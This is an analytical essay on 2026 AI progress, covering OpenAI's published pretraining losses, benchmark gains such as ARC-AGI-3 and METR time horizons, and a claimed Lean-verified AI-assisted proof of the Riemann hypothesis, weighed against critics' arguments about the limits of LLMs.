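DonanımHaber's *Google'ın yıldız yapay zeka araştırmacısı OpenAI'a transfer oldu* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Shazeer would lead the company's research on AI architecture. Transformer suggests that the transformer's future looks less certain if even one of its inventors is looking beyond it. But 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, relaying The Information, says that his job is both to explore new architectures and to keep developing the transformer. It also says that he had led the pretraining of Google's newest Gemini models. Altman had praised Google's pretraining in his internal memo the previous autumn, so OpenAI may have wanted Shazeer as much for his knowledge of the existing method as for new ideas.

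A language model does not have to be a transformer. If Shazeer found a better architecture and OpenAI trained a model with it to predict text, the result would still be an LLM.

### Billions against hundreds of billions

Together, the known sums are small for this industry:

| Company | Money raised |
|---|---|
| World Labs | $1.23 billion |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | over $1 billion |
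| Odyssey (interactive world models) | at least $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | at least $13.5 million |

The amounts in the table total about $3.6 billion. Meta paid four times as much in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, and Zuckerberg promised to spend hundreds of billions on data centres. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 alone was $9 billion. The Associated Press wrote in June 2026 that investors were committing trillions to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. One trillion dollars is nearly 280 times the table's total. Google's deal to bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues cost more than twice what AMI Labs raised to build a rival to the LLM.

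Because of this gap, it is unfair to conclude that the alternatives don't work by comparing today's world models with today's LLMs. Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's chief executive, describes current general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and GPT-2 gave little idea of what LLMs would become. If he is right, world models also need an enormous increase in scale, and the data will be harder to get. GPT-3's developers could collect text from the internet, but world-model companies want first-person video of ordinary tasks. Some startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

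## New measurements of pretraining progress (2026)

People argued about Orion and GPT-5 without knowing either model's pretraining loss. OpenAI later published the losses for a series of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the publication date as 22 November 2026.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains the measurement in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tests each model before post-training on code from its own codebase and averages the loss over all the tokens. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed, held-out snapshot, meaning that OpenAI keeps it out of the training data and doesn't change it between models.

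OpenAI calls the result log-perplexity, another name for loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as guessing a coin toss.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
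| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 2.27 |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |

The values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is a rough figure from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. These losses cannot be compared with Chinchilla's much higher 1.94, which was measured on ordinary text.

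Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. He wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set an initial limit or a date. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

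His stated motive was safety, but the chart was also good publicity for a company that had reportedly struggled with pretraining a year earlier.

### How fast the loss fell

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after that. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart.

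To convert these rates into perplexity, one has to know which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the chart's measure as the average negative natural logarithm, the same definition of loss that the Chinchilla formula uses. On that basis:

before February 2026: e^−0.022 = 0.978, so perplexity fell by 2.2% a year

after February 2026: e^−0.156 = 0.856, so perplexity fell by 14.4% a year

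Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate.

The figure of seven is less reliable than it looks. Three years at 0.022 a year is a fall of 0.066, which is less than the fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Most of the "slow" progress therefore came at the very beginning, and the main line of models was almost flat afterward. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, and the 2026 rate is about 40 times as fast. That faster rate is also based on only a few models released in less than a year. It is safer to say that OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell quickly.

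### GPT-4.5 and the long gap

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, released in between, is the exception, with a lower loss. OpenAI's other models began to improve with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. So for about a year after GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's newer models were built on base models that predicted code worse than GPT-4.5 did.

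The series also helps answer whether GPT-4.5 fell short of what the scaling laws predicted, a question its launch left open. The loss fell by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, less than half as much as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This matches what employees told reporters about Orion in 2024.

A rough calculation suggests that the scaling laws predicted a larger improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A later model reached 0.76 on this test, so the floor can't be higher than that, and GPT-4o was at least 0.144 above the floor. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts that it would close about 30% of that gap, an improvement of at least 0.043. The actual improvement was 0.028, about two thirds of that minimum.

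This isn't proof, because the tenfold increase is a guess by outsiders and DeepMind fitted its formula to ordinary text. But the test consists of code, and a shortfall on code would be expected if two of Bloomberg's sources were right to blame a lack of coding data for part of Orion's weakness.

By late 2025 some observers were claiming that OpenAI had gone a long time without a successful large pretraining run. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it "basically common knowledge" that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and links to the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

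OpenAI's figures mostly support this claim. GPT-4.5 contradicts it if success means a lower loss, since OpenAI finished a large run and the model predicted text better, but not if success means a base model that OpenAI could afford to keep selling and building on, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

The figures cannot show how much of the gap was due to failure and how much to choice. A developer that reaches the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model has made progress, but a chart of loss against time would not show it. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI was deliberately economising. But Altman's 2025 internal memo reportedly acknowledged trouble with pretraining, so both failure and choice probably contributed.

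### Is the acceleration real?

According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible. He also says that OpenAI admits its held-out data are limited.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics worry that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, and two models predict the whole file equally well, with a total loss of 910. The old model's loss per token is 910 / 1,000 = 0.91, and the new model's is 910 / 950 = 0.958. The new model looks worse by 0.048, which is more than GPT-4.5's gain. The chart could be missing some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This would make the flat period look flatter, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began in 2026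 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes instead of tokens. If the file above is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 910 / 0.693 / 4,000 = 0.33 bits per byte.

Pachocki says he used OpenAI's codebase because the company relies most on those numbers to judge its pretraining. He admits that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Code could also overstate the general abilities of newer models. If OpenAI put much more code into its training data in 2026, its loss on code would fall faster than its loss on history or law. This seems the most plausible way for the chart to exaggerate general progress. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that produce gains.

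The test may be contaminated, because holding its files out of training doesn't remove every near copy of them. Programmers reuse code, and a later version of a file may differ from the test version by only a few lines. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, that code could also be unusually easy for later models trained on similar output. There is no direct evidence that either happened.

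The test set is small, so tiny differences, such as the 0.002 between o1 and o3, are unreliable. A fall of more than 0.1 is unlikely to arise by chance, because every model is tested on the same files and an unusually hard file raises all their scores. The greater risk is that a few projects at one company don't represent code in general.

The best outside check comes from Microsoft. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819. Suleyman therefore considers the two companies' numbers directly comparable. If Microsoft trained on different data, as seems likely, losses well below GPT-4.5's don't depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training set. Microsoft's result doesn't check the older models' losses, so an error in the flat part of the curve is still possible.

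These doubts make the size of the acceleration uncertain, and it may have been less sudden than it looks on the chart. But they give little reason to think that pretraining stopped improving in 2026.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper helped start the race to scale, replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper praises OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. It calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what RL adds afterwards.

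IT之家 reports his comparison of the losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's ability scores rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranked third in ability. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

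Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do, he wrote, without lowering its perplexity.

These figures support the weaker claim against LLMs, that pretraining alone is not enough. They are also evidence against the claim that progress stopped when pretraining stalled. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

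They also make it harder to say what the lower losses of 2026 achieved. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing "groundbreaking results" in mathematics once the company upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz believes this account but objects that it doesn't show the lower loss caused the results, since everything else about the models was improving too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 flagship, credits the model to big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

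### More computing power or better use of it

A loss can fall because a developer uses more compute or because it uses the same amount more efficiently. OpenAI plotted its losses against time, but Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish these causes.

Working backwards from the loss doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows the floor for this test. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with his measure. The following table assumes that the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 through extra compute alone and that, as in the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor:

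| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60, then 0.46 | 6 times as much |
| 0.50 | 0.40, then 0.26 | 18 times as much |
| 0.65 | 0.25, then 0.11 | 250 times as much |

A sixfold or even eighteenfold increase seems possible for a company that had been limiting its pretraining while it built data centres, but a 250-fold increase does not. If the floor is high, most of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods or data.

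Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide independent evidence on how much better methods and data can contribute. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models using different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable when the training data differ. Better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and better models and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

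If those two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The largest training runs behind these estimates used 10^19 operations, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. Steady gains of this size would not by themselves bend OpenAI's curve in February 2026, so something must have delayed them or released them all at once.

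gw proposes roughly this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of saved-up improvements, and then used computing power it previously couldn't exploit. Spud and GPT-6.2 were about five or six months apart, which is enough time for another large run if outside estimates that one takes three to four months are right. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on and criticises METR for omitting it.

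A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when developers would complete one-gigawatt data centres, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas.

The more alarming explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". But he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he thinks it could conceivably make a sudden burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. His explanation for 2026 is close to gw's. His modest estimate of automation's role is more believable because fear of automation is central to his case for limits, which gave him a reason to emphasise it.

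### Did rivals return to larger base models?

Microsoft provides the clearest measurement, since MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, is level with the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had already described in detail how it pretrained an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI (2026) says that it processed its own data from start to finish and used no text generated by language models in pretraining. It then emphasised science, maths and coding to build a foundation for reinforcement learning, treating pretraining and RL as parts of one method.

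Kaplan's chart shows the loss of Anthropic's models falling over time, but he also disclosed, according to IT之家, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and many used far less. Because 10^26 operations is about 30 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, these models were not necessarily small, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have relied on enormous training runs for most of them.

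"Most" allows exceptions at the top of the range, where Anthropic sells its Mythos and Fable models. Kaplan's reply lists four recent models from smallest to largest base model, with Fable 5.2 last, after Opus 5.5. Anthropic's range therefore now includes a base model larger than that of Opus.

It is harder to say how much a larger base model contributed to Anthropic's recent progress. A METR investigation, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes it look like a continuing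 acceleration.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may have started large-scale RL later.

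Kaplan's figures partly contradict this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7 points over its predecessor in February 2025 with nearly the same loss. RL was evidently helping Anthropic by then, though perhaps not yet on a large scale. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster progress is only weak evidence of a return to pretraining, even though its base models were improving.

The evidence covered so far on Meta and the Chinese developers is more about their methods and intentions than their base models. Meta's straight-line chart for Muse Spark plots the gains from RL, so it doesn't show how good the base model was. When DeepSeek released V3.2, it said it planned to scale up pretraining to address that model's weaknesses, so it had a reason to return to pretraining regardless of what happened to OpenAI.

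## What the newest models can do and where they still fail (2026)

Lower loss and more RL matter to the question of AGI only if they make the finished models more capable. By late 2026 LLMs could do many of the things critics had earlier said they could not, especially in mathematics. Their remaining failures were mostly in physical skills, reliability and work that no program can check.

### Games without instructions

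ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of puzzles, no longer separates the best models. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it, at 52 cents a puzzle, compared with o3's 87.5% in 2024.

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces still puzzles with small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then finish a series of levels. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so the test comes close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. People can solve every game. The best LLMs could do almost nothing at first, according to ARC Prize's published results:

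| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores date from the same day and differ because of the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory. In a long game, the record of screens and moves grows, and the harness determines which parts of it the model keeps in view. The Standard harness treats every company's model the same way, while the Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

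ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% score is arguably more relevant to whether a system built on an LLM can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, since people also use their own memory when they play. The model was the same in both tests, so it probably failed on the Standard harness more because it lost track of the game than because it couldn't work out the rules.

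Chollet has warned that skill can come from training alone, which is a reason for caution because every developer knew after March what kind of game to practise on. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Longer tasks and harder problems

METR's time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, also grew quickly:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
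| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The exact numbers change when METR revises its measurements. After the revision in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's horizon is about 60 times GPT-4's, compared with 25 times in Epoch AI's earlier comparison. In March, METR made another correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the last row is a lower limit. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from 89 days to about four months.

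AI can now also solve nearly all the problems in the hardest mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its most difficult set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The corrections may account for part of the improvement, but they cannot explain most of it.

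FrontierMath's problems have known answers, however. A model could solve all of them without discovering anything that mathematicians did not know.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood cases, all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2.

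Mathematicians care because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that count is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, if a repeated root counts each time it repeats. Suppose that someone wants to show that a set of N points is small, and can build a polynomial that has a root repeated m times at every one of them. Then

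N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d / m

More repetition gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians can detect the repetition with calculus, because a repeated root is also a root of the derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the primes.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has the same effect as one more repetition. For a sum over primes of length X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

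Alpöge says he supplied the direction. He had two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, one of them new, and he guided the work towards a setting where they might also apply. He credits Claude with the length of the chain and with technical command of an area he knew little about, and wrote that his own account of those parts "might make zero sense".

Press accounts disagree about who thought of the chain. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits Claude, while Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with its length. According to the note, the earlier ideas "led us" to it.

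OpenAI also contributed unintentionally. The work began when a person, Alpöge, recognised one of the rival lab's published arguments as Stepanov's method without the repetition and saw how it could be used. His timeline covers about six weeks, starting on 6 October with a step that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as an OpenAI announcement, and ending on 16 November.

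This division of credit, unlike the correctness of the proof, depends on the account of an Anthropic employee. He announced the proof the week the company went public, called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false.

### What Lean checked

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code but no written proof. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which an author spells out every step of an argument and a small program called a kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. It states five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

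Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run every file through Lean's own kernel | all accepted |
| Run the proof through nanoda, a kernel that other programmers wrote | accepted all 1,484,729 declarations it needed |

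A kernel cannot check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the famous problem or an easier one with the same name. Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Maier reports that volunteers read that definition themselves and that two programs confirmed the code proved exactly that statement.

The review took a day, though Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement from 21 November in which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof. Two of the kernels the groups used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran his own checks, put the chance that anything was fishy at "approximately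 zero", according to Maier.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that six kernels accepted it.

### The proof in December

By December, specialists had little doubt that the theorem was true, but nobody could explain the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

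Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three companies' models, is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its main ideas, a conflict between how divisible certain objects must be and how large they can be. As a simple example, a positive whole number divisible by 1,024 cannot be smaller than 1,024. Root.cz also lists two other write-ups, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

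Many outlets also reported a 250,000-page written version. Alpöge later said this figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage", though it compiled.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026. It expected the path to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. The prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided about the prize.

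### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's claim about another of Clay's million-dollar problems was less certain. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite values. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) goes too far in calling the problem solved. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, people have not yet verified the solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Clay still referred to "claims" in its December statement.

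Lean has also changed when mathematicians announce results. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians used it as a time-stamp for the recent Navier–Stokes papers, to claim a theorem before they could explain it properly. An early announcement therefore no longer implies that anyone understands the argument.

### Did a language model have a new idea?

Marcus has complained that any LLM success might come from something similar in the training data. The Riemann proof cannot have been in that data, because nobody had found it yet, but Stepanov's method surely was. The important question is how far the model went beyond known ideas.

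Earlier results were more limited. In August Anthropic published a partial result about the zeta function, which its model found after being asked to prove the whole hypothesis. The company presented this as an example of AI extending mathematicians' ideas. The paper lists the model as its author and credits a staff member with posing the problem and guiding the investigation (Claude, 2026).

In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the October proof used many things people had toyed with but not put together. At first glance he thought the November proof was different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. That impression could change as people work through the argument.

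A chain of √X theta lifts is a new idea by the ordinary standards of mathematics. Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem since his student days, thought that hearing it would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". People also make many of their discoveries by combining known tools in new ways. The result is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot produce new ideas at all. Yuan Cao's argument that truly new ideas slip through the holes in an LLM's knowledge could hold only if "truly new" meant something much stricter.

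It is less clear what the model could have done without Alpöge. The August attempt had a different guide and probably a weaker model, so comparing the two attempts does not show how much of the result came from Alpöge and how much from the model. A fair test would give the November model the same problem without his two ideas.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sooner than almost anyone expected. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that people and AI might prove the hypothesis together by 2050, TechSpot reports. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

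Eugenia Cheng, also a mathematician, objected in The Observer that this was not mathematics. She compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection is about what mathematics is for. The dispute was about whether LLMs can reach such results at all, and her comparison implies that they can.

The most important limit is that this success came in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof. Marcus had already tied the success of reasoning models to checkable tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears advanced AI far more than Marcus does, made nearly the same point after the proof, writing that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The two disagree about how much of the world can be tested.

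### Cars and household robots

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. In reply, LeCun compared AI with teenage drivers and eight-year-olds. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since billions of hours of training data had not produced a car that could drive in all conditions.

NDTV quotes three unnamed users who disagreed with him. One pointed out that a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had 17 years of training. That is fair, but 17 years at 15 waking hours a day is only about 93,000 hours, and even one billion hours of driving data is more than 10,000 times that.

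Another user replied that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, whatever one calls them. LeCun's standard, "Level 5", means driving anywhere and in any conditions that a person could manage. Both can be right, since the user was talking about safety and LeCun about how widely the skill transfers. A car could be safer than people in the cities where it operates and still fall short of Level 5.

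The third compared LeCun to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The comparison is partly fair, because LeCun listed maths among the weaknesses of LLMs that same year. But one example becoming outdated does not show that the next one will.

None of the three answered the point about household robots. People supplied the intermediate goals for Meta's V-JEPA 2, but a robot clearing a kitchen table has to set such goals itself. Companies that avoid LLMs have not built such a robot either, so the failure is not specific to LLMs.

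### Learning that lasts

Sutton's complaint that LLMs do not learn on the job also still stands in 2026. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game within a session, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether it would play better a week later. OpenAI's harness raised the score by managing the information available to the model, which is more like taking better notes than learning a skill.

Notes can carry earlier work into a new project without any change to a model's memory. Sernau's team and Claude, for example, started from the 17 million lines that Alpöge and Claude had written. This works well for mathematics, where people can write down everything that matters. It is harder to see how notes could teach a robot to hold an egg, or a model to judge which of a company's customers are about to leave.

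### Reliability

A time horizon of 16 hours describes tasks that the model fails half the time. Few employers would accept that. If a model fails at a constant rate as it works, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, the length of task it can complete with probability p is

length = 16 hours × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
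| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

These figures are illustrative, because METR did not measure the last three levels this way and models do not fail at a constant rate. They still explain why someone can find an LLM astonishing on a difficult project and useless for a payroll that must be right every time. The UK AI Security Institute found that the horizon at 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months. If the horizon at 99% grew equally fast, it would rise from 14 minutes to 16 hours in about two years.

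A checker changes this calculation. In the proof assistant Lean, a wrong step wastes time but does no lasting harm, because the kernel, the program that checks proofs, rejects it and the model tries again. Most office work has no comparable checker.

LLMs are also unreliable at estimating their own abilities. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate in which Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude's confidence was misplaced, though human forecasters were badly wrong too.

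### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research tests reliability and judgment together. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

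According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Help Net Security in September, a person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In a guest post on the newsletter Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam notes, also from OpenAI's figures, that the company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Each experiment therefore took about 78 times as many tokens.

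That ratio exaggerates the waste. Scarce chips limit how many experiments OpenAI can run, however fast code is written, and the experiments may have become larger or better. Still, the ratio shows that the amount of text a model writes is a poor measure of research.

Research also involves choosing which problems to work on. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that as AI makes proofs plentiful, the scarce skill will be judging which results matter. Alpöge used that skill when he saw what OpenAI's argument was missing. Nobody has yet shown that an LLM can consistently make such judgments without guidance from a mathematician like Riemann or Alpöge.

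### What counts as scaling a language model?

The successes of 2026 came from systems that combined large language models with reinforcement learning, proof checkers, harnesses and sometimes thousands of agents. Critics can therefore argue that pure scaling did not produce these results, while developers can still credit the language models.

In August a small team at Anthropic set Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, using a new harness. Agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. The agents built on Mathlib and other formal proofs that people had written earlier.

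RL counts as scaling an LLM on any reasonable definition, since it trains the same network. Lean, by contrast, is symbolic software of the kind that Marcus has long wanted to combine with neural networks, and he could fairly claim some credit for the idea of a hybrid. But Lean's kernel only checks proofs. It proposed none of the steps in the Riemann proof, so the new ideas must have come from Alpöge or the model.

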